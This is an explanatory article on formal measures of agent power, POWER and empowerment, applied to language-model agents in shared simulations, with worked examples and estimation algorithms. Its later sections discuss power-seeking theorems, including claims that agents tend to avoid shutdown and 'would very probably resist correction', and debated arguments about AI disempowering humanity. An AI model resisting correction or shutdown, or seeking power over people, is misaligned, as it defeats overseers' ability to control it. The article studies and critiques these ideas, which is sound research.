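# Formal measures of power and empowerment for language-model agents in shared environments

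## What does it mean to measure an agent's power in a shared environment?

Formal measures of power quantify how much an agent can do in its environment. They come from information theory and from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act for reward. The two best known are POWER, which averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals, and empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Researchers first developed both for a single agent, but many current simulations put several language-model agents in one environment.

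Suppose a researcher runs such a simulation, in which a dozen language-model agents trade, talk and compete for a few hundred rounds. Afterwards, she wants a number for each agent's power. Her software already stores two candidates, the money each agent holds and the number of messages it has sent, but either could mislead her.

### Money and messages

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), treated money and other resources as a "base" of power that is inert until someone exploits it to change others' behaviour. The philosopher Peter Morriss calls the reduction of power to resources the vehicle fallacy. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that it is no fallacy if one measures resources relative to what others hold, since the power of money depends on its distribution. A researcher should therefore at least measure agents' shares of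 wealth rather than the sums they hold. But the rules of the simulation matter too. In the experiments of *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing rules such as who may contact whom and in what order agents act, with the same agents and payoffs, affected the outcomes of language-model simulations about as much as large differences between model families did.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents running the same language model draw on a common pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original 120. In the symmetric game, all four choose at once and none may take more than 30. In the "king" game, three agents choose under those rules, then the fourth sees what they took and may take everything that remains. The king starts with no more money than the others, so a measure based on starting wealth would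 assign all four agents equal power. Yet the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds fell by 76.7 per cent on average across six models from the symmetric game to the king game, though with only five runs per model and game.

Message counts fail for a different reason: agents that speak equally often can have unequal influence. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, the program picks a speaker and a listener at random, so all agents speak equally often on average. The speaker utters one of three meaningless five-letter labels, and the listener adds it to a memory of the last twenty labels it heard. Eight agents ran a large model, eight a medium one and eight a small one, and each group began with its memories full of its own label. In all seven model families tested, the population most often settled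 on the strongest model's label. For the Gemma 4 family, this happened in 78 per cent of 108 trials, compared with the third expected by chance. The advantage largely disappeared when the three models were nearly equal in size and came from different families.

Agents can also send many messages and have little influence. Moltbook is a social network where language-model agents post and comment, with more than two million registered and no human members. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that Moltbook's agents hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with, and that no lasting influencers emerged. Their evidence on adaptation comes from the content of posts, so it could miss influence that shows up elsewhere. Still, it is a reason not to rank agents by how much they write. Dahl gave a similar example with people, in which a company president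 announces every new policy and the top officials comply at once, but each policy came from the head of sales.

### Decision processes and games

Power concerns what an agent could bring about, which holdings and message counts don't show because they describe what happened. To measure power, a researcher needs a description of the environment that also covers the actions nobody took. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, and an invented example with doors is enough to explain its parts.

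In the door example, one agent chooses among *k* doors, each leading to a room where it stays forever. A *state* is the complete situation at one moment, such as standing before the doors or being in room 3. An *action* is a choice available to the agent, such as opening a particular door. The *transition probability* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It is always 0 or 1 in this example, but in most environments outcomes are partly random. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

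The *reward function* $R$ adds a goal to this setup by assigning a number to every state. Changing the goal changes $R$ but leaves the doors and rooms the same. In the door example, each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so each full set of draws represents one possible goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the same distribution in a small worked example.

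The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. The *value function* puts these pieces together. It is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

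The *optimal value* $V_R^{*}(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from the state $s$. Turner and colleagues interpret it as the agent's ability to achieve the goal $R$.

With several agents, the decision process becomes a *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. Each agent has its own policy and reward function, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions, so the transition probability becomes $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$. An environment is *shared* when its transitions depend on more than one agent's actions.

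In a second invented example, the switch example, agents A and B each set a switch up or down. A ends up in room 1 if the switches match and in room 2 if they do not. The rewards of the two rooms are again independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. As with two doors, A has two actions and two possible rooms, but the room A ends up in now also depends on B's choice, so calculating A's value also requires knowing or assuming how B will behave.

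### Entropy and mutual information

Empowerment needs two further ideas. *Entropy* measures uncertainty, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before it lands. A coin that comes up heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and a later state $S'$ it is

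$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the later state that remains once one knows the action. Suppose an agent lays a coin on a table, heads or tails with equal probability, and nobody touches it. An outsider who does not know the agent's choice is 1 bit uncertain about the coin. Telling her the choice removes all of that, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If someone picks the coin up and tosses it in the meantime, the agent's choice tells her nothing and the mutual information is 0. If a knock on the table turns the coin over eleven times in a hundred, it is about half a bit.

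If the agent lays the coin heads up every time, the mutual information drops to 0 because there is no uncertainty to remove, even though the agent could have laid it tails up. The mutual information therefore depends on the agent's habits as well as on the table and the coin.

Dahl defined a similar measure without information theory. A's power over B is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, minus the probability that B responds that way if A does not. In his example, a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99 per cent chance if the teacher threatens to fail them in the course, so the teacher's power is 0.98. When the two probabilities are equal, A has no power over B. Dahl notes that B's response is then statistically independent of A's action, which is exactly when the mutual information between them is zero.

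The two measures treat disobedience differently. If a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son, who would otherwise have stayed at home, always goes swimming, Dahl's measure can fall to −1. Mutual information is never negative, and it is as high for perfect defiance as for perfect obedience.

### Four things called power

The power an agent *has* is what it could bring about from its present state, whatever it actually does. Philosophers call this a dispositional view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites Steven Lukes's view that power is a potential that may never be realized. In a decision process, this power depends on the state and the transition probabilities. In a game, it also depends on how the other agents behave.

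How much of its power an agent uses depends on its policy. The kings in Borah's game all had the same right to empty the pool. GPT-4o in that role took on average about 30 per cent of what the others had left, and in a run that Borah plots it took very little until the final round. GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent, and every one of its runs ended after a single round. The amounts taken therefore don't measure the power the rules gave each model, since GPT-4o had the same power as GPT-4o-mini and mostly did not use it. The same distinction applies to empowerment, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce, and effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows.

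An agent *seeks* power by moving towards states in which it has more power. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to offer, on average, at least as much power as those the other leads to. Under this definition, the agent doesn't have to want power or have any idea of it. Borah's kings did not seek their position, since the rules gave it to them. An agent that hoards money from the first round may be seeking power even though it has hardly any. A researcher also needs a measure of the power each state offers before she can say which actions seek power.

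*Power over another agent* is, in Dahl's intuitive definition, A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A broader definition, which suits simulations, is how far one agent can change what another obtains or can do. In the switch example, B may have power over A because B's switch helps decide which room A enters. Political theorists disagree about how power over others relates to an agent's own capacity to act. Some theorists surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat it as one kind of capacity, while others think the two are different concepts that no single account should merge. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept of social power. In any case, they must be measured separately because one can change without the other. For example, an agent that could lock half of another agent's doors would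 have power over it without being able to enter any more rooms itself.

### Observations, actions and logs

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives observations as text and acts by producing text, tool calls or moves. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) models such an agent within a decision process by separating the underlying state from the text the agent observes. The policy then belongs to the model together with its prompt, which can include standing instructions, stored memories and the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Two agents that run the same model with different memories can therefore have different policies.

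A society simulation places several of these agents in a shared environment for many rounds. In *The Energy Society* (2026), each round is a day. The program first lists the available jobs. Every agent then recommends an action for every agent, including itself, and gives a short reason. After that, the agents decide what to do. An agent's observation consists of the job list, the recommendations, information about the others and a memory of its last ten rounds. Its action is a structured tool call. A recommendation is both an action of the agent that makes it and part of what the others observe.

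What an agent observes can differ from the actual state, sometimes by design. In another version of Borah's game, the king sees the true size of the pool and announces a figure, possibly a false one, and the other agents see only the announcement. Song and colleagues point out that two differently phrased sentences can report the same position on a grid, so a program that counts distinct texts would count two states where there is one. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) warns that a model may also respond differently to the same social fact depending on whether it is presented as a count, a percentage or a story about a named person. The state may also include the agents' own memories, which are the only thing that changes from one step to the next in the naming game of Minegishi and colleagues.

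A simulation's log holds at least each agent's *trajectory*, the sequence of its observations and actions in one run, and a careful researcher also stores the underlying state. Even a complete log of one run doesn't show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by how closely the Senate's decisions matched their recorded votes. A senator who guessed the majority's view and voted with it, whom Dahl called a chameleon, would rank at the top without influencing anyone. Telling chameleons from leaders required observations of what senators did before the vote, and Dahl doubted that many existed. A simulation can record what agents do before a decision. Researchers can also restart it from a saved state with one agent's action changed and see what follows.

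## How does POWER turn option value into a number?

A state has option value if it leaves open choices that are worth having, before anyone has fixed the agent's goal. In the door example, standing before three doors is better than standing before one, because whatever rewards the rooms turn out to hold, the agent can pick the best of three. POWER measures how much better, on average over many possible goals. Turner and colleagues define it as

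$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, which specifies the goals under consideration and the weight of each, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over goals drawn from it. As before, $V_R^{*}$ is the optimal value for the goal $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward of the agent's current state, because nothing the agent does can change it.

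The remaining rewards, from the next step onwards, have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on. These weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns the total into a weighted average. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER also lies in that range.

### POWER in the door example

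Suppose the agent stands before $k$ doors. Whatever the goal, its best policy is to open the door to the room with the highest reward. It then collects that reward at every later step, so the weighted average for that goal is just the highest of the $k$ rewards. POWER is the expected value of this maximum. The chance that $k$ independent uniform draws all fall below $x$ is $x^k$, so

$$\text{POWER} = \int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

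This gives 1/2 for one door, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The second door adds 1/6, but the tenth adds less than 1/100, because one more random room rarely beats the best of nine. The discount factor doesn't affect these values, since the agent reaches its room in one step and the reward never changes afterwards. No state can have more POWER than the average reward of the best state in the environment. A state has that much if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and stay there.

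Now suppose there are two doors, but the agent lands in the wrong room 10 per cent of the time. The better room has an average reward of 2/3 and the worse one 1/3, so POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.633. If the agent landed in the wrong room half the time, its choice would make no difference, and POWER would be 1/2, the same as with a single door, although a count of the doors would still be two.

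### How to compute it

Few environments allow such a shortcut, so a researcher usually has to estimate POWER by sampling. She draws a reward for every state and solves for the optimal values. She then subtracts the present reward and normalises to get the score for one goal. She repeats this with fresh draws and averages the scores. In the two-door case, each score is the larger of the two rewards, so a draw of 0.31 and 0.84 gives 0.84. After a thousand draws, the average typically lies within about 0.01 of 2/3.

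Most of the work goes into solving for the optimal values. A standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly applies the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

until the values stop changing. The optimal policy is then to take, in each state, the action that attains the maximum. One run covers all states at once, so the same draws give POWER everywhere in the environment.

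The researcher needs a list of all the states to draw the rewards. She needs the transition probabilities for every action in every state to apply the update, including actions that no agent has tried. She also needs a solver that finds or approximates the optimum for every goal she samples. A small grid or maze meets all these conditions, and Turner and colleagues point to code that computes POWER with uniformly distributed rewards for small deterministic environments.

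### The discount factor and the distribution of goals

The researcher has to choose $\gamma$ and $\mathcal{D}$ herself, and either choice can reverse a ranking. Compare the two-door hall, where POWER is 2/3, with a staircase. From the staircase, the agent must first spend one step on a landing, whose reward is also uniform between 0 and 1, and then chooses among three doors. The landing has an average reward of 1/2 and the best of three rooms 3/4, so POWER on the staircase is

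$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

POWER on the staircase is 0.625 at $\gamma = 0.5$, less than in the hall, and 0.725 at $\gamma = 0.9$, more than in the hall. The two are equal at $\gamma = 2/3$. A short-sighted agent therefore has more POWER in the hall and a far-sighted one has more on the staircase, so the researcher should choose a discount factor that fits the number of rounds she cares about.

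POWER can also fall as the agent becomes more far-sighted. In one environment from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state where it cannot remain. With uniform rewards, POWER is close to 2/3 when $\gamma$ is near 0, because only the next step counts and the agent gets the better of two rewards. It falls to 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

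The distribution of goals matters at least as much. Suppose the rewards of the two rooms off the hall are uniform between 0 and 0.5, and the reward of a third room, behind a single door elsewhere, is uniform between 0.5 and 1. POWER is then 1/3 in front of the two doors and 3/4 in front of the single door. In an extreme case given by Turner and colleagues, the only goal considered is to be in a state that the agent can never leave, and that state has the highest possible POWER. A POWER figure therefore means little unless the researcher reports the distribution with it.

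### POWER-seeking actions and what "most" goals favour

Once every state has a number, the earlier definition of seeking power becomes a formula. Action $a$ seeks more POWER than action $a'$ in state $s$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\left[\text{POWER}(s')\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a')}\left[\text{POWER}(s')\right]$$

Suppose one action leads to the two-door hall, where POWER is about 0.67. A second action leads with equal probability to a nine-door hall (0.9) or a one-door hall (0.5), for an average of 0.7. The second action counts as seeking more POWER, although half the time it leaves the agent with less.

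Whether a capable agent would take the gamble depends on its goal. The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about how often goals favour such actions. In these theorems, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the claim as oppose it. For example, suppose a fork has one room on the left and two on the right, and a goal assigns the rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three rooms. Of the six possible arrangements of these rewards, two put the best reward in the left room and four put it in a right room, so more of them favour going right. Each arrangement counts equally, however unlikely it is that anyone would build an agent with that goal.

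The main theorem applies this to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, the case where $\gamma$ approaches 1. For such agents, only the long-run pattern matters, meaning the share of time they spend in each state. Suppose one set of reachable patterns contains a copy of another, so that swapping the names of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with any pattern outside the two sets that could be best for some goal. Then for most reward functions, it is optimal to end up in the larger set rather than the smaller. "Most" allows for ties here, so the larger set is optimal at least as often as the smaller. A companion result shows that, at every discount factor, a state whose options include a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as that state for most distributions of goals.

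In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run patterns reachable. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward therefore avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's score. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about shutdown in models where it is a single state the agent can never leave.

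The condition about copies is strict. Suppose the agent at the fork lands in the wrong one of the two right-hand rooms 10 per cent of the time. It can be certain of reaching the left room but not a chosen right-hand room, so the right side no longer contains a copy of the left and the theorem does not apply. Now suppose a goal assigns a reward of 1 to two of the three rooms and 0 to the other. If the 0 falls on the left room, the agent should go right. If it falls on either right-hand room, the agent should go left, which is worth 1, while going right is worth only 0.9. Going left is therefore better in two of the three placements, although POWER, averaged over all three, is still higher on the right, at 0.93 against 0.67.

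An action that leads to a higher-POWER state can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but with uniformly distributed rewards the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek POWER is therefore false in some environments, so it can't be true by definition.

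### Why the theorems concern optimal policies

In these theorems, a goal favours an action only if some optimal policy for that goal takes it. The results can therefore be proved without modelling how an agent learns, but this limits how well they apply to trained agents, which rarely act optimally in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that agents in most real tasks observe only part of their situation. They also write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. An appendix defines a variant of POWER for agents that do not act optimally.

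In his dissertation, Turner (2022) was more confident. He concluded that, since most agents' goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", and he extended the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures besides optimal ones. When another researcher objected that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, he had at first defended them as a useful simplification, but he later came to regard that defence as a serious error. He also came to think that the first paper confuses the reward used in training with the goal that the trained agent pursues, and that the theorems are informative about agents that plan with goals of their own, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

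POWER's reliance on optimal value matters less for measuring power than for predicting behaviour. A researcher can use optimal value to describe what a state makes possible without assuming that any agent will achieve it. But if an agent could never find the optimal policy, POWER will overstate what that agent can do.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against reading the theorems as forecasts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he criticizes the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument needs the third claim, which is the strongest. Thorstad writes that money would help him with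 many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also questions whether the choice favoured by most rearrangements of an agent's goal is relevant to its behaviour. An agent acts on the goal it has, or on its uncertainty about that goal, so the rearrangements don't affect its choice. They would matter if its designers could easily have given it one of the rearranged goals instead. But designers choose rewards deliberately, and the claim that they could easily go so wrong needs an argument. In Thorstad's example, an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values of these acts rank another act above helping her, but this is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm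 her.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a follow-up paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, so most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond anything they prove. He is right, and the theorems alone are weak evidence about what any particular agent will do. But the objection doesn't undermine the definition of POWER, because a researcher can let $\mathcal{D}$ stand for the range of tasks she might assign instead of treating it as a prediction. POWER then measures how well placed an agent would be for a task drawn from that range.

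Another of Thorstad's arguments does affect the measurement. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each state represents something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Thorstad presents a dilemma. A sensible agent might see that these states are much alike and value them alike, in which case counting states is little help in predicting what it will do. Or agents might really go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy substitute for shutdown.

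The same problem arises in the door example. With one door, POWER is 1/2. If the researcher instead describes the room behind it as two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, each with its own door and an independent reward, POWER rises to 2/3. With 99 wallpapers, it would be 0.99. Yet the agent can't do anything important that it couldn't do before. The same mistake can occur with text when two phrasings of one situation count as two states. Giving the same reward to states that differ only in unimportant ways brings POWER back to 1/2, but the researcher must decide which differences matter because the formula doesn't specify them.

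### Tarsney's result

Even if everyone agrees on the states, a ranking by power may depend on what kind of goals agents have. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves this for agents that maximise expected utility in finite decision trees. Their goals are generated by a random process that favours no outcome over another, excludes no possible goal and almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

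His proof compares two situations, illustrated here with four rooms. In the "veto" situation, the agent rules out one room and then lands in one of the other three at random. In the "favourite" situation, it names a room and lands there half the time, and in each of the others one time in six. An agent that is easy to please finds three rooms perfect and one worthless, while an agent that is hard to please finds one perfect and three worthless. For both agents, the room that differs from the rest is equally likely to be any of the four. The table gives the value of both situations for these agents, and for goals with independent uniform rewards.

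| Goals | Veto | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto, because it lets the agent avoid the only bad room. The hard-to-please agent prefers to name a favourite. The uniform distribution produces an exact tie, so the disagreement doesn't show there. These distributions all treat every room alike, so the reversal doesn't come from favouring particular rooms, unlike in the earlier case with one richer room. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations can guarantee that random agents are at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two situations as the lower-ranked one.

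Some pairs of situations can still be ranked. If an agent could achieve everything from one situation that it could from another, and more, then a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. For example, it is more likely than not to choose a hall with three reliable doors over a hall with only two of those doors. Tarsney considers such clear cases rare in practice, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

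POWER always produces a complete ranking because the researcher supplies the distribution over goals that Tarsney's agents leave unspecified. This doesn't contradict his theorem, but some of the ranking then comes from the researcher's choice rather than from the environment. To see how much, she can compute POWER for both easy-to-please and hard-to-please goals. Where the two rankings agree, she has better grounds for saying that one agent has more power than another. She should report any disagreement by giving both numbers and the goals that produced them.

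Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for any goal, and coming close to absolute power is nearly as good. But when many agents compete and even the strongest cannot come close to absolute power, he expects the general usefulness of power to be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do. Most society simulations are closer to this second case.

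## How does empowerment measure an agent's control over its future?

Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't require a researcher to choose a distribution over goals, a choice that can change the ranking of states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a measure of control that would suit any animal or robot. They noted that a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee of high status and a person with money all have more options than their peers, and that Othello strategy improved once players learned to value having many available moves. But counting available actions is too crude, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

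Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent's actions as a message. In information theory, a channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, possibly with errors, and its *capacity* is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out. Here the signal is a sequence of $n$ actions, the channel is the environment, and the output is the reading of the agent's own sensor $n$ steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

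$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s_t = s)$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of actions, $p(a^n)$ is the probability of each sequence, and $S_{t+n}$ is the later sensor reading. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it can't react to what happens along the way. If the agent can see the whole state, as in the door example, the later state can replace the sensor reading.

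If an agent chooses among $k$ reliable doors with equal probability, an outsider is $\log_2 k$ bits uncertain about which room it ends up in, and learning which door it chose removes all of that uncertainty. No other way of choosing lets her learn more from the door, because uncertainty about $k$ rooms can't exceed $\log_2 k$ bits. Empowerment is therefore 0 bits for one door, 1 for two, about 1.58 for three and 3.32 for ten. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes empowerment as reflecting how many distinct states an agent can reliably bring about.

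Suppose the agent chooses between two doors but lands in the wrong room 10 per cent of the time. An outsider who knows which door it chose still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about which room it is in, so empowerment is 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits. If the agent lands in the wrong room half the time, empowerment is 0.

### Why the definition takes a maximum

The coin example showed that mutual information depends on the agent's habits. Capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing actions. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, capacity depends only on how likely each outcome is after each action.

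The action distribution that achieves the maximum is used to score the state, and the agent need not follow it. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that even an agent trying to increase its empowerment would behave differently. Such an agent would move towards states with high empowerment, whereas the maximising distribution makes the outcomes of actions from the present state as informative as possible about which actions were taken.

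A researcher also cannot assume that the agent chooses every action equally often. Suppose there are three doors, two of which lead to the same room. If the agent opens each door a third of the time, it ends up in that room two-thirds of the time, and the mutual information between the door it chooses and the room it enters is 0.918 bits. If it opens each of the two duplicate doors a quarter of the time and the other door half the time, it enters both rooms equally often and the mutual information reaches 1 bit. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule for deterministic environments. The best distribution gives each action sequence a probability inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same state, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent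 can reach in exactly $n$ steps.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are partly random, the best distribution is usually harder to find. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with any distribution $p(a)$ that gives every action some probability, then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the overall probability of each later state, $p(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s' \mid a)$.
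2. For each action, compute how far its outcomes depart from that overall pattern, $D(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$.
3. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{D(a)}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The average of $D(a)$, weighted by $p(a)$, is the mutual information under the current distribution. For two doors with a 10 per cent error, suppose the calculation starts with probabilities of 0.8 for door 1 and 0.2 for door 2. The agent ends up in room 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Opening door 1 changes this probability little, so $D$ is only 0.116 bits, while for door 2 it is 1.324 bits. Step 3 multiplies 0.8 by 1.084 and 0.2 by 2.503, and after rescaling the probabilities are 0.634 and 0.366. The table shows four rounds of the calculation.

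| Round | Probability of door 1 | $D$ for door 1 | $D$ for door 2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.116 | 1.324 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.314 | 0.816 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.443 | 0.628 | 0.526 |
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.498 | 0.565 | 0.530 |

The probabilities approach an even split and the mutual information approaches 0.531. In every round, the capacity lies between the mutual information and the largest $D$, so after four rounds the researcher knows that it is between 0.530 and 0.565. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the gap between two such bounds to certify its capacities to within a hundred-millionth of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

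An even split is best here only because both doors are equally unreliable. If door 1 always works and door 2 leads to the wrong room half the time, the algorithm converges to a 60 per cent probability of opening door 1. The capacity is then 0.322 bits, slightly more than the 0.311 bits from an even split.

The algorithm needs the probability of every later state after every sequence of actions. With five actions and a horizon of twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences. The number of states can grow even faster, since a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible values. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) says that in continuous environments a program has to estimate the quantities in the algorithm's first two steps by sampling, which is too slow for a robot to do while it acts.

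### Effective empowerment

A researcher who has only recordings of an agent faces a further problem, because they show the agent's own choices and not the ones that would maximise the mutual information. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore drop the maximum. Their *effective empowerment* uses the mutual information between an agent's present action and a later state under the policy it actually follows:

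$$I_\pi(A_t; S^{+} \mid s_t)$$

Here $S^{+}$ is a state a random number of steps ahead. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the typical distance, which is about ten steps at $\gamma = 0.9$. Myers and colleagues add up these amounts along a run, giving later ones less weight, while Song and colleagues average them over the states the agent visits, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

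Suppose an agent faces two reliable doors and always opens the left one. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could determine which of two rooms it enters. Its effective empowerment is 0, because an outsider who knows its policy learns nothing from seeing which door it opens. Its effective empowerment would be 0.469 bits if it opened the left door 90 per cent of the time, and 1 bit if it opened each door half the time. For the same actions and the same later state, effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment.

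The agent that always goes left may be perfectly competent, since the left room may be its goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show more generally that an agent pursuing a given goal without randomness generates no information through its actions. Its actions become informative only when its goals vary. If each room is the goal in half of the runs and the agent always opens the correct door, the mutual information is 1 bit across all runs but 0 among runs with the same goal. A measurement of effective empowerment therefore depends on which runs the researcher pools.

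When an agent's goals vary, how close it comes to its empowerment depends on the environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the agent had eight actions and five possible outcomes. One outcome was its goal, and it took the action most likely to produce it. With all five goals equally likely, the mutual information between actions and outcomes averaged 0.497 bits, or 85 per cent of the average capacity of 0.585 bits. But the state with the highest capacity also had the highest mutual information in only 57.8 per cent of the environments.

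### Estimating empowerment from samples

Mohamed and Rezende found a way to estimate empowerment without listing all states or knowing the transition probabilities. They start from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. Instead of measuring how well the action predicts the later state, one can measure how well the later state reveals the action. They train a neural network, the *decoder* $q$, to guess the action sequence from the first and last states, and use the inequality

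$$I(A; S' \mid s) \;\geq\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A \mid S', s)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*, and the two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. For the two noisy doors with an even split, a perfect decoder that sees room 1 assigns 90 per cent to door 1, and the bound is 0.531 bits. A decoder that assigns only 70 per cent gives 0.363 bits, and one that assigns 99 per cent gives 0.323. Errors in the decoder can lower the bound but never raise it above the true value. A second network learns which action sequences to try, so the method still searches for a maximum.

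Mohamed and Rezende checked the method against Blahut–Arimoto in small rooms with at most 400 states. Their networks received only images of the rooms. In an environment with two rooms, the correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 1.00, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked locations better than they recovered exact values in bits. Empowerment was highest near the doors. In a larger set of experiments, a fixed box reduced empowerment nearby because it blocked the way, while a box the agent could push increased it. Most large environments have no exact values to compare against, so the evidence for the estimates there also has to come from the small rooms.

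Myers and colleagues replaced the decoder with *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to tell real pairs from false ones. It receives a state, an action and several candidate later states. One of the candidates really followed, while the others come from elsewhere in the recordings. By learning to give the real one the highest score, the network learns how much more likely each later state is after this state and action than it is in general. Another network learns the same thing without seeing the action. Subtracting its score leaves

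$$\log \frac{P(s^{+} \mid s, a)}{P(s^{+} \mid s)}$$

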